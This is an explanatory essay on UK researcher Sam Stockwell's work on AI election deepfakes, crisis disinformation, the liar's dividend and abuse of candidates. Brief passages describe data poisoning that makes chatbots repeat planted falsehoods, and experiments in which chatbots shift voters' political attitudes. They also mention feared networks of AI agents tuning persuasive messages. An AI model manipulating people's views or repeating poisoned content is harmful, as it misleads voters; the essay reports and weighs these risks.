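# Sam Stockwell's views on election deepfakes and harm to public information

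## Who is Sam Stockwell, and what is the argument?

Sam Stockwell is a UK researcher who studies how people use artificial intelligence to mislead the public, first around elections and more recently after terrorist attacks, riots and other crises. He works at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, submitted to a House of Commons committee in January 2025, Stockwell explained that the institute is the UK's national body for data science and AI, and that its defence and national security teams do policy and technical research on new technologies. He was a research associate at the time, and a senior research associate by February 2026, when Horton (2026) quoted him in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*.

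Stockwell was lead author of the three reports CETaS published on AI in the 2024 elections. He presented the first at a Science Media Centre press briefing, *AI deepfakes and election misinformation*, alongside academics from Oxford and Edinburgh.

Much of this work concerns deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A deepfake may be misinformation, which is any false or misleading content, or disinformation, which is such content spread with intent to deceive. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because many of the people who made political deepfakes in 2024 said they were joking.

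Stockwell holds that nobody has produced good evidence of AI-made content changing who won an election. He also holds that such content does harm by leaving voters unsure what is real and bringing abuse on the people it depicts, and that UK law, most of it older than the technology, may not be adequate to deal with it. Second-order harm is damage that does not depend on anyone changing their vote. One form is a chilling effect, in which people stay out of public life or keep quiet because they fear abuse. Another is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This advantage grows as the public learns that fakes are possible.

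### The fear of a deepfake election

In *AI disinformation* (2024), an article for The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Stockwell put the number of people eligible to vote in 2024 at about 4 billion, in more than 60 countries. That record coincided with the spread of AI tools that let almost anyone make fake images, video and sound from a typed prompt. (Fewer people voted than could have. CETaS later wrote of more than 2 billion voters in at least 50 countries, in a passage that Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* quoted.)

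Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted in June 2023 that the 2024 elections "are going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI content. The New Republic later cited his remark as an example of pundits stoking fears. In March 2024 the University of Surrey announced its own report on AI and elections under the headline *Three months to save democracy* (2024). In *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, Carter reported a survey in which 87.4% of people in the UK said they were concerned about deepfakes affecting election results. A survey of people's concerns cannot show how many of them had ever seen a political deepfake or believed one.

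CETaS published its first report on 29 May 2024, five weeks before the UK voted on 4 July. The researchers considered what an attack might look like at each stage of an election, and Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024) summarised their timeline. Before polling, someone might use AI to smear a candidate, to claim falsely that a candidate had withdrawn, or to make deceptive adverts. During polling, fakes would more likely be about how, where and when to vote. Afterwards, someone might use bots and deepfakes to declare a winner before the count was in, or to allege fraud.

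Only some of the threats in this timeline depend on persuading anyone. A fake notice about a polling station can cost a candidate votes without changing anyone's opinion, and a fake video of ballot-stuffing does its damage after voting ends. So even the first report covered much more than the popular scenario of a convincing video that swings an election at the last minute.

### From the UK election to riots and terrorist attacks

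Stockwell wrote the May 2024 briefing, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*, with Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop, according to That Tech Dive's *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024). An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or behaviour through deception. The four authors judged that AI had so far had a limited effect on particular election results, but they saw a risk of a "degraded and polarised information space", as quoted by TechInformed. They urged two regulators, Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, to act before polling day.

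In August, after the UK election, Stockwell wrote in The Strategist that the feared "tsunami of AI fakes" had not come. Only a handful had gone viral, and the most prominent disinformation problems came from older features of social media, such as influencer accounts and the algorithms that recommend posts. The September 2024 briefing counted 16 viral cases in the UK election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. Each case was a single item or a cluster of AI-made content that had spread widely during a campaign.

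The final report followed in November and covered the US presidential election. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes its finding that the volume of viral AI disinformation in that election was "far higher", though "still relatively moderate". CETaS again found no measurable effect on the result.

In January 2025 Stockwell shared the findings in evidence to Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which was reviewing the 2024 general election. This evidence focused more on the law. Online campaign material in the UK must already carry a digital imprint stating who published it and on whose behalf. Stockwell asked the government to also require a content provenance record for any digitally edited advert. This record is data attached to the file that shows how the advert reached its current form and who changed it.

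Stockwell's essay *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, published on 17 November 2025, discussed what had changed in that year's elections. It covered financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, disinformation that was harder to debunk, and data poisoning, in which people plant false material where AI systems will pick it up, so that chatbots repeat it.

In February 2026, CETaS published a report on crises instead of elections. As Horton described it, the researchers reviewed existing work, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which falsehoods made or spread by AI played a role, from the murders of three girls in Southport that month to the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025.

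The September 2024 briefing and the November 2025 essay list Stockwell as the only author. The May 2024 briefing had four authors and the November 2024 report had six. Stockwell prepared the evidence to Parliament, but it was submitted under the institute's name. Press coverage tends not to distinguish between these texts, and to mix in comments by Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, who has often appeared in the same articles.

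Stockwell's focus moved from elections to crises more gradually than the list of titles suggests. In his January 2025 evidence, he had already told the committee that these threats "go beyond just AI technology and official election periods". He also raised this concern with The House, a magazine about Parliament, before the crisis research began. In *What Can British Politics Do To Stop AI-Generated Disinformation?*, Martin quoted him asking how, after another attack like Southport, anyone could stop "information voids being filled with deepfakes" of the scene.

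The election reports sorted remedies by whether they acted on the making of false content, its spread, or the way people take it in. *Riot Starter* (2026), Stockwell's article for the security magazine Intersec, applies much the same sequence to crises. After Southport, people used AI generators to make songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. Channel3Now, a news site that Stockwell describes as AI-driven and apparently short of human editors, was the first to publish false information about the suspect. In the last stage, people ask chatbots about an event that is still unfolding, and the chatbots search the internet and may repeat whatever has gone viral. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, identified old footage from an airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

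Stockwell's language about harm is stronger here than in the work on elections. He writes that AI threats in these crises "contributed" to confusion, conspiracy theories and real-world harm. In comments quoted by Horton, he calls them a "growing threat to public safety" that he thinks society is not yet ready to handle. The count of 15 crises does not by itself support these claims, because it records where AI content appeared, much as the election counts did, and does not measure how much worse that content made events. Stockwell acknowledges that the violence in Southport had other sources, citing a parliamentary inquiry that blamed the lack of factual information about the suspect, which left room for rumour.

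### Are the public messages consistent?

Stockwell's tone in the press has changed with the timing of the election. In May 2024, during the campaign, The Independent's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says* reported him saying that there was "no clear guidance or expectations" to prevent the use of AI for false electoral information, and that regulators should "act quickly before it's too late". In September, after the vote, he began with the reassurance that "there remains no evidence AI has impacted the result of an election". By November he was combining reassurance with warning. Carter's *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats* reported him saying that people should be reassured by the lack of evidence, "but there can be no complacency".

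Read alone, the first of these could make Stockwell seem to be predicting a deepfake election, and the second could make him seem a sceptic. His article with Babuta in the May 2024 issue of Intersec adds to the confusion, because it ran under the headline *Ticking Time Bomb* (2024) but in its second paragraph they warned "against fears that AI will directly impact election results".

The reassurance and the urgency conflict much less than they appear to, because the reassurance is about results so far, while the urgency is about preparation (whether parties and regulators had any rules to follow) and second-order harm. One can reasonably doubt that AI will decide an election and still want the Electoral Commission to issue guidance before one, particularly when guidance is easy to issue and the date of the vote is fixed. Both messages were present from the start. In the May coverage, Babuta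 supplied the calmer one, saying "we shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure", and a newspaper reader could easily have missed that the two quotations came from the same press campaign and reflected the same position.

Stockwell's view that the fears are overstated fits with his warnings about election outcomes only if he means that AI had not visibly changed a result by the end of 2024, though it might yet. His August 2024 article, which reported only a handful of viral fakes, also says that "the risk of mis- and disinformation influencing election outcomes is much more serious" now that ordinary members of the public can make convincing fakes. In his January 2025 evidence, he told MPs that the risk of an effect on results is higher in local and regional contests, where voters may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

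Other researchers went further in an MIT Technology Review article, part of which CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, republished that September. They wrote that efforts to influence elections with AI "have not been fruitful" and that the trend was "unlikely to change" in the votes still to come that year. Stockwell made no such forecast. His wording has changed from "no evidence" in September 2024 to "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect in the submission to Parliament four months later. The later phrase is more cautious and probably the better guide to what he thinks.

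Stockwell also regards alarm as harmful in its own right. He told the committee that "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI threats was creating conditions in which conspiracy theories could thrive. His example was a parliamentary candidate whose profile picture looked AI-edited. Rumours spread that the candidate, who was real, did not exist, and the candidate received online abuse. *Lessons Learned* (2025), another Intersec article under Stockwell's name, quotes Babuta as saying that malicious content and the fear of interference "can be equally damaging to democracy".

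If that is right, warnings do some harm themselves, and this applies to CETaS's warnings as well as Schmidt's. An appeal to act "before it's too late", a few weeks before polling day, adds to public unease even when the report behind it is measured. Stockwell could fairly answer that regulators seldom move without public pressure, and that the briefing's demands were addressed to them, not to voters. But newspapers reported it to voters anyway. Stockwell's position is consistent, but it involves a trade-off between getting officials to act and keeping the public calm, and in May 2024 Stockwell leaned towards getting officials to act.

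## Did AI change any election result?

Stockwell's reassurance about election results is based on three counts that CETaS made of AI content in 2024, and on an argument about why that content was unlikely to have changed many votes.

### What CETaS counted

For the May 2024 briefing, the researchers looked at national elections around the world since January 2023 and found signs of AI interference in 19 out of 112, or about 17%. The share may well have been higher in a finished sample, because the 112 included elections that Stockwell and Babuta described as "forthcoming in 2024". The researchers also compared results with opinion polls and, as TechInformed reported, found no clear evidence of significant differences. This comparison is a sensible way to detect the effect of a late shock, such as a fake recording released two days before the vote, but a poor way to detect slower effects,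 since content that changed opinions early in a campaign would have changed the polls too. Polls are also often wrong by a few points, which is enough to hide a small effect.

The September briefing counted 16 viral cases in the UK and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections. They were found through closer monitoring during June and July 2024, according to IET (2024), the professional body for engineers. Stockwell told Parliament that CETaS had "closely monitored open-source literature", material anyone can find, and most of the UK examples in his evidence come from news organisations such as the BBC and Channel 4 News. So CETaS could usually count a fake only after somebody had noticed and reported it. Stockwell did not say in the evidence how many views an item needed to count as viral. A fake audio clip reported by the BBC, in which the Labour politician Wes Streeting appeared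 to swear at someone over the war in Gaza, got more than a million views on X around polling day.

The low UK count has some outside support. *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, UK Election Analysis' academic review of AI-made media in the campaign, also found only "a few potentially impactful cases" of disinformation, most of them in Facebook's library of adverts.

CETaS found more viral content in the US election than in the earlier elections. Examples included smear videos, fabricated celebrity endorsements and networks of automated accounts. The operators of one network used an AI-enhanced software package to create fake profiles on X that could like and repost one another's posts. CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three of the most prominent deepfakes had spread. The results, which Gilbert + Tobin summarised, are the most detailed evidence in the three reports on who shares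 such content.

### Why the content probably moved few votes

Stockwell gave Parliament two reasons for doubting that AI content had affected results. The first was that AI-made fakes were a small share of the misleading material in circulation, much of which was ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers. The second was that voters see a huge amount of political material over a campaign lasting weeks or months, so a deepfake can matter only if enough of them see it, remember it and give it weight against everything else they have seen. In May 2026 he told MPs that one deepfake alone "is probably not enough", and that only about 6% of UK voters in a poll by Turing colleagues could recall a specific political deepfake from the 2024 campaign (Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

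Stockwell reported in The Strategist that most of the automated accounts investigators found during the UK campaign used no AI-generated election material. They relied instead on astroturfing, an older method in which many fake accounts post thousands of comments to make a party or policy look more popular than it is.

CopyCop, an operation with strong connections to the Russian-affiliated disinformation network Doppelganger, wanted to confuse the UK public about the war in Ukraine and reduce support for military aid. Its operators had AI chatbots rewrite real news stories to suit those aims, then published the results as news. Many of the articles still contained the instructions to the chatbot, so they were obviously machine-edited and attracted little engagement. Stockwell told the committee about a Russian article aimed at British readers that contained a leftover prompt along the lines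 of "Russia is good, Ukraine is bad".

AI made the CopyCop articles easy to write. Some reached tens of thousands of people, but only after Russian media influencers shared them with their existing audiences, often hiding where the articles came from.

That sort of carelessness is easy to fix, and others have since done better. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI had recently detected. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. So although CopyCop is good evidence that AI added little in 2024, it is weaker evidence that AI can add only a little.

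Stockwell's other reason was that people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with their message already, so the fakes reinforced existing divisions instead of swaying undecided voters. For example, someone who detests a candidate may believe a fake video about them and still vote as planned.

The US tracking analysis partly supports this. The ten most influential users who shared a parody video of Kamala Harris were all prominent Americans with right-leaning views who had shared misleading content before, and none looked like a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk, who had publicly backed Trump, reshared it. The top ten sharers of a fake video of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump were more mixed. Three were news providers and one was a fact-checking organisation, and all four reported that the video was fake.

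But these findings describe who shared the videos, and the argument depends on who watched them. Ten famous accounts can reach millions of users, and CETaS could not tell how many of those users were undecided. A fake might also affect a result without changing anyone's mind, by angering a candidate's supporters enough that some vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. Stockwell's reasoning makes it unlikely that deepfakes converted many voters, but it offers little evidence about their effect on turnout.

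### How much can "no evidence" tell us?

Open-source monitoring can show that a fake existed and roughly how many people saw it, but not how anyone voted. To measure an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and only the platforms have data on who saw what. For this reason, Stockwell has called for researchers to have better access to platform data. Researchers outside CETaS face the same difficulty. According to *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, from CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, there is no agreed framework for measuring the effects of foreign information operations.

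View counts are a poor measure of a video's influence, because many viewers do not believe what they see. CREST's *Using social media data to understand the impact of information threats* examined 42 accounts that had interacted with posts of a video with more than 4 million views. It classed 25 as believers and 17 as sceptics, one of whom wrote that "Starmer needs to go but this is clearly fake". The sample is tiny, but it is a reason not to assume that 4 million views means 4 million people were deceived.

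Counting viral cases can also miss activity in private messaging groups and phone calls, which monitors cannot observe. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, quotes a warning from the AI company Anthropic about operations that focus on building relationships and joining communities, and so never go viral. Such an operation could succeed without adding to CETaS's count.

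How much weight "no evidence of an effect" can bear depends on how likely the method was to find an effect if there was one. If deepfakes had shifted a national vote by ten points, somebody would almost certainly have noticed, in the polls or in the result. If they had shifted a few hundred votes in a marginal constituency, nobody would have. The CETaS evidence makes the large effect very unlikely and leaves the small one open. (Asking voters directly does not settle it either. In one survey that Gilbert + Tobin cite, 48% of US respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice, but people are not reliable judges of why they voted as they did.)

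Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reach a conclusion close to Stockwell's, but they base it on research into how hard it is to persuade voters of anything, rather than on counts of fakes. They argue that AI misinformation matters only if AI boosts false content more than reliable content, the false content reaches people and holds their attention, and those people find it persuasive. They regard attention as the main bottleneck. The internet already offers more misinformation than most people want, and the minority who consume a lot of it seek it out, so producing more does not increase demand.

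The experiments they cite are mostly about campaigning. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Their own nine experiments also found an average effect of zero. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and found small effects on turnout.

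If 754 adverts have so little effect, it is hard to believe that one or two fake videos do much more, but the comparison is imperfect. Viewers know that an advert is meant to persuade them and can discount it, whereas they take a successful deepfake for a record of a real event. The average effect of zero also comes from general elections, in which most voters have firm loyalties and hear from many sources. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information is circulating. That is the case in many of the local contests Stockwell worries about.

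### Does the finding still hold?

The UK government still took a similar view in January 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that recent elections "did not see the scale and sophistication of AI anticipated" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Internet*, 2026). But Linzer and Harper (2025) wrote in *Countdown to the Midterms* that people should not mistake the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 for stability.

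Stockwell's November 2025 essay also suggests that the situation has changed. Some of the developments he describes there have little to do with election results, such as scammers impersonating politicians to get money. But he also reports that people had used AI to try to manipulate results by lowering turnout, and that the conduct of some political parties was making misuse worse. The attempts to lower turnout matter here because most of the reasons not to worry are about persuasion, and even a voter who can't be persuaded to switch sides may stay at home after hearing that the election has been cancelled.

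Something very like this happened in Ireland's 2025 presidential election. A deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election would not go ahead, and it urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly went on to win. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK Electoral Commission, raised the case at a Conservative Party conference event in October 2026 (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). He said that a similar video in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes".

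This was a prediction, and Ball's article contains no measurement to support it. Connolly's victory does not refute it, since a candidate can lose votes to a fake and still win. Simon and Altay point out that people quickly accept big, simple facts when sources they trust agree on them, as they did when Queen Elizabeth II died. A withdrawal is that kind of fact, so a false report of one might be unusually believable, but broadcasters and the candidate could also correct it unusually fast. A false report a week before polling day would probably do little damage, but one on polling day might last the few hours needed to change a close result. This scenario limits Stockwell's reassurance more than any other in this debate, because the fake could affect votes without changing anybody's political opinions.

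### Are voters seeing more deepfakes now?

Voters are probably seeing more deepfakes than they did in 2024, although the available figures measure different things. In *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*, Lepper (2026) reports that the think tank Demos polled more than 2,000 people in the month before the May 2026 local elections, and 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician online. The Independent's *UK faces 'democratic emergency' as 16 million see political deepfakes online* (2026) converted this into about 16.5 million adults. But Monaghan (2026), in *Big Tech is failing our democracy*, cited a survey taken after the May elections in England in which only one in ten had seen a deepfake.

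The wording probably accounts for much of the gap. Demos asked about any AI-generated video, audio or image of a politician, which would include obvious jokes and perhaps a party's own publicity, whereas "deepfake" suggests something meant to pass as real. The 6% figure for 2024 is lower still, but those respondents had to recall a specific example, which is harder. All three figures depend on people recognising AI content, so they would miss anyone who was completely fooled by a fake and count anyone who mistook a genuine clip for one.

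Figures from the organisations that look for fakes also have different denominators. AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of what the fact-checking charity Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). But fact-checkers choose claims that look worth checking, on every subject from health to war, so this figure doesn't measure how much of what voters see is AI-generated. The Electoral Commission's trial of a detection system in May 2026 found ten seriously misleading posts. Stockwell told MPs that this was out of 900,000 posts, but Rangarajan later said it was out of about three million, of which the software had flagged 147 for staff to review. The commission was looking for content that could disrupt the election or mislead people about voting, a much narrower category than AI-made content about politicians.

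Even a handful of dangerous posts can reach millions of voters, because one clip can have a very large audience. Smith and Maitland (2025), in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK's Prime Minister and Government*, found 73 accounts posting fake announcements by Keir Starmer, apparently to make money from engagement. Some of the videos had more than 500,000 views. Many people who saw one could truthfully have told Demos that they had seen a political deepfake, even though the video may not have been about an election.

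So Stockwell's argument about quantity is weaker than it was in 2024. His argument about the audience has held up better, as have Simon and Altay's points about attention. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek used engagement figures to report that in late 2025 the network analysis firm Graphika was still finding that influence campaigns using AI had a limited ability to reach real users.

### Chatbots are a different route

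The research that most complicates the reassuring view is about conversations with AI rather than deepfakes. In evidence to MPs, Nottingham AI Safety Initiative accepted the CETaS count but called identifiable fakes "only the most visible slice of the risk". It cited experiments published in 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science and by Lin and colleagues in Nature. The conversations shifted people's political attitudes in several countries and on hundreds of issues, and had larger effects than traditional campaigning.

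A chatbot can respond to each person's objections for as long as they keep talking, and it can do so without saying anything false, whereas a deepfake is the same for everyone and works only if people believe it is real. Simon and Altay accepted in 2025 that chatbots could persuade, but doubted that they were more persuasive than the best existing messages. In the field experiments they review, traditional campaigning had an estimated average effect of zero in general elections, so outperforming it would not be enough to show that chatbots can change a result.

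Simon and Altay also cite early evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying facts and answering a person's objections. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot was very good at reducing belief in false conspiracy theories but did not reduce belief in real ones, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. If that holds generally, it would be harder for a chatbot to persuade voters of something untrue, though Simon and Altay concede that it could still select facts to defend a dubious position.

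A change of attitude in an experiment could matter in a close election if it lasted, carried over from an issue to a vote, and was not offset by equal persuasion from the other side. Very many people would also have to complete a political argument with an AI. Simon and Altay note that participants in the experiments they discuss were paid to do so, and that in 2025 campaigns could still reach voters more cheaply by ordinary methods.

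However, one in five respondents to the Demos poll had already used an AI service to find out about the May 2026 elections, and chatbots can misinform voters without anyone intending it. When Demos tested several services before the Scottish election, more than a third of the answers contained factual errors, and ChatGPT gave a polling date that was wrong by more than two months. The data poisoning that Stockwell describes would add deliberate errors to these accidental ones. BISI's *AI-Driven Information Warfare* argues that the problem is probably larger than the documented cases, because researchers found those only through systematic testing.

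Stockwell worries that a hostile state could use networks of AI agents, which act without step-by-step human direction, to monitor social media, work out which messages persuade people, and keep adjusting them. He told MPs in May 2026 that this had not happened yet but was a concern for the next three to five years.

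## What harm can deepfakes do without changing a result?

### Confusion and lost trust

If deepfakes changed few votes in 2024, the case for acting on them depends largely on their indirect harms, of which Stockwell mentions confusion most often. He told Parliament that AI-made material had become so realistic that some users said they did not know whether the election content they saw was genuine. He thought this could keep voters from getting accurate information and make content harder to verify long after an election. In The Strategist, he described how people who cannot tell which content is AI-made also stop knowing which sources to trust.

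The main evidence of such harm is that users said they were confused, but people can fake confusion. BBC's *This wasn't the social media election everyone expected* describes how, under the fake clip of Wes Streeting, one account asked "Is this real???????" and another insisted that it was. Both accounts were connected to the network of left-leaning activists who were spreading the clip, so the question did not come from a puzzled voter. But some real users told the reporter that the clip and the comments had left them unsure what to trust, and Streeting said that another politician had at first believed the recording.

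Stockwell did not estimate how many voters were confused, but Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) gives some idea of how many might be. In its survey, 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake in the previous six months, and only one in ten felt confident of spotting one. Low confidence becomes harmful when people start to reject things that are true, though it may also lead them to check a source before sharing it.

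Even when deepfakes are rare, they can lead people to doubt genuine videos, because people only have to know that fakes exist. In remarks reported in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, Stockwell said that only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections came from AI tools, but that AI was still adding to confusion about what to trust.

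### The liar's dividend

Anyone embarrassed by genuine material benefits when people doubt that it is real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend in a 2019 article in the California Law Review. The November 2024 CETaS report added examples from the US presidential campaign of people mistaking real events for AI fakes. Gilbert + Tobin mentions one of these, a claim that President Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake because his skin colour looked unnatural.

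Biden had nothing to gain from that rumour, so it illustrates public suspicion more than a liar's dividend. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* has closer examples of the dividend. Donald Trump falsely said that a montage of his gaffes, released by the Lincoln Project, was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the lieutenant governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. An expert called Robinson's claim "nearly impossible". The practice has continued. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Adam Rose of the Starling Lab for Data Integrity gave the example of people dismissing real videos of a man named Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers.

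These cases show that people try the excuse, but not that it works. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested its effect through five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The researchers then asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

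Among participants who had read about the scandal, the false claim about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments, compared with silence, and the false claim blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and political psychologists generally call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.) In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people who identified with the rival party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

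The claims had no significant effect in three of the four tests where participants had watched the scandal on video. In the other test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

This is a problem for the theory, because only the video tests were about deepfakes. In the text tests the politician called a written story false, which politicians did long before AI. Another experiment compared the claim about uncertainty with other replies. The claim beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. So a politician who claims "misinformation" may gain little more than one who just says "I never said that". Schiff and colleagues add that plain denials may work better now than they used to, but their experiments could not test this.

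They also looked for damage to trust in the media and found none when they compared false claims with silence. Trust may already have been too low to fall much, since only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no false claim said they trusted the media. Testing the effect of a single false claim also reveals little about what years of them might do.

The reassuring result about video is probably the most out of date. The experiments ended just as convincing AI generators were becoming widely available, and viewers who assumed in 2021 that video was hard to fake have much less reason to assume it now. The researchers did not test audio alone, the form the Streeting fake took. A politician caught on a genuine audio recording today might do better by blaming AI than these figures suggest, though this is a guess.

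### Abuse of candidates

Harm to the people shown in fakes is easier to establish, because it doesn't depend on changing what voters think. According to The Strategist, CETaS saw spikes in online harassment of candidates targeted by fakes during the UK campaign. The activists behind the Streeting clip also targeted other Labour politicians and some from Reform UK. The BBC found that some of their clips were plainly absurd, while others made candidates appear to say politically damaging things. In Warsaw, Stockwell said that a defamatory deepfake of a candidate can pose "serious threats to their safety", as quoted by Poland Insight, and that the issue is then no longer only one of free expression.

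Sexual deepfakes can do harm without deceiving anybody. During the 2024 campaign, Channel 4 News found more than 400 digitally altered images of over 30 female UK politicians on a single website, according to CARE's *Top politicians were victims of deepfake pornography* (2024). Dehenna Davison, who had just stood down as a Conservative MP, found it "quite violating". The Labour politician Stella Creasy said she felt "sick" when she heard, and that the images were about "power and control", not sexual pleasure. The former cabinet minister Penny Mordaunt later spoke on the BBC about being targeted by such deepfakes while she was an MP. Huxford's *We must fight the deepfake future* (2025) treated her account as a call for action.

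The Guardian's *British female politicians targeted by fake pornography* (2024) reported that many of the images were years old and that some were crude edits rather than AI-generated. So the 400 images are good evidence of long-running abuse, but not of a sudden surge caused by AI or the election. In evidence to Parliament, Stockwell kept these images separate from misinformation and treated them as a form of sexual harassment or discrimination. That seems right, because a correction does nothing for the victim.

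He is more tentative about a chilling effect. He told the committee that if such cases continued, there "may" be an effect on women's willingness to stand, and he gave no figures on people who had decided against it. Such an effect is hard to detect. Angela Rayner, Gillian Keegan, Mordaunt, Priti Patel and Creasy, all on the Guardian's list of targets, were candidates in July 2024, even though many of the images on the site had been there for years. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because Creasy, for one, seems to have learned of the images from the broadcaster, and established politicians have more to lose by leaving. The people most likely to be put off have never stood, so they do not appear on any list of candidates. To find them, researchers would have to ask people who had thought about standing why they didn't, and then separate the effect of deepfakes from that of all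 the other abuse politicians receive.

### Can warnings do harm too?

Stockwell cited the case of Mark Matlock, Reform UK's parliamentary candidate in Clapham and Brixton Hill, as an example of harm from AI hype. Matlock came fifth and missed the count because he had pneumonia. Social media users then began to claim that he did not exist. Full Fact confirmed that he did, and found that people had shared one such post almost 6,000 times. "There's been a lot of nastiness which is unnecessary," Matlock said in the BBC's *Reform fake candidates conspiracy theories debunked*.

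The case only partly supports Stockwell's point. Matlock admitted using AI to alter his campaign photo, including adding a tie, according to the caption on a comment article by Burrows (2024), *The misinformation crisis is upon us*. People who thought the picture looked artificial were right about the picture. Another candidate in the same election campaigned through a chatbot called AI Steve, so the idea of an AI candidate was less far-fetched than it might seem. Months of talk about deepfakes probably made the rumour easier to believe, but the altered photo and Matlock's absence from the count might have been enough to convince people anyway.

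Something similar happened in the US the following month, when Trump claimed that a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out the irony that people mistook a real photograph for a fake after months of public warnings about a surge of AI deception.

In the evidence to Parliament, Stockwell responded to the objection that CETaS's own warnings feed this suspicion. Stockwell asked for a "balanced, evidence-based view" and cautioned that too much negative speculation about AI could damage public confidence in election outcomes. The same document describes good uses of AI. During the campaign, for example, fact-checkers used it to work out which of the candidates' misleading claims to check first.

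This answers the charge of exaggeration well, but it only partly answers the objection. The liar's dividend depends on the public knowing that fakes are possible, and people learn that from accurate warnings as well as inflated ones. The experiments provide slight evidence of this. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and calling a real video a deepfake helped the politician only in the later study. Schiff and colleagues suggest growing familiarity as one possible reason, but the later study also took place just after the US midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and drew its participants from a different survey company.

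Voters would have heard about deepfakes even if CETaS had said nothing, but it can influence what warnings tell people to do. In one of the experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim eliminated the gain in support. A warning that tells voters where to confirm that something is genuine should therefore do less damage than one that tells them anything might be fake.

CETaS found that deepfakes often reached their largest audience after mainstream outlets covered them, even when the coverage made clear that they were fake. In its November 2024 report, CETaS therefore urged the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates most UK newspapers, to add viral disinformation to its guidance on reporting major incidents, as Stockwell explained in Intersec.

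### From elections to crises

Stockwell wrote the February 2026 report on crises, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, with Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. It covers events where the best reasons for calm about election deepfakes do not apply. A fake usually has to sway a great many voters to change an election. But after an attack, people want information before anyone has it, and a false rumour can do serious harm if it moves a few hundred people to violence.

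The report's main UK example is the aftermath of the Southport murders, when a false name for the suspect appeared on Channel3Now, the AI-driven news site. Its owners had set it up through a company that advertised AI-written content as a source of passive income, and had used AI to repackage articles to look more credible. The report, as quoted in The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news after major incidents*, concluded that AI-generated misinformation, "monetised through digital ad networks", had helped to bring divisive falsehoods into public discussion. Rumours that the killer was a Muslim immigrant spread widely, and days of anti-Muslim rioting followed.

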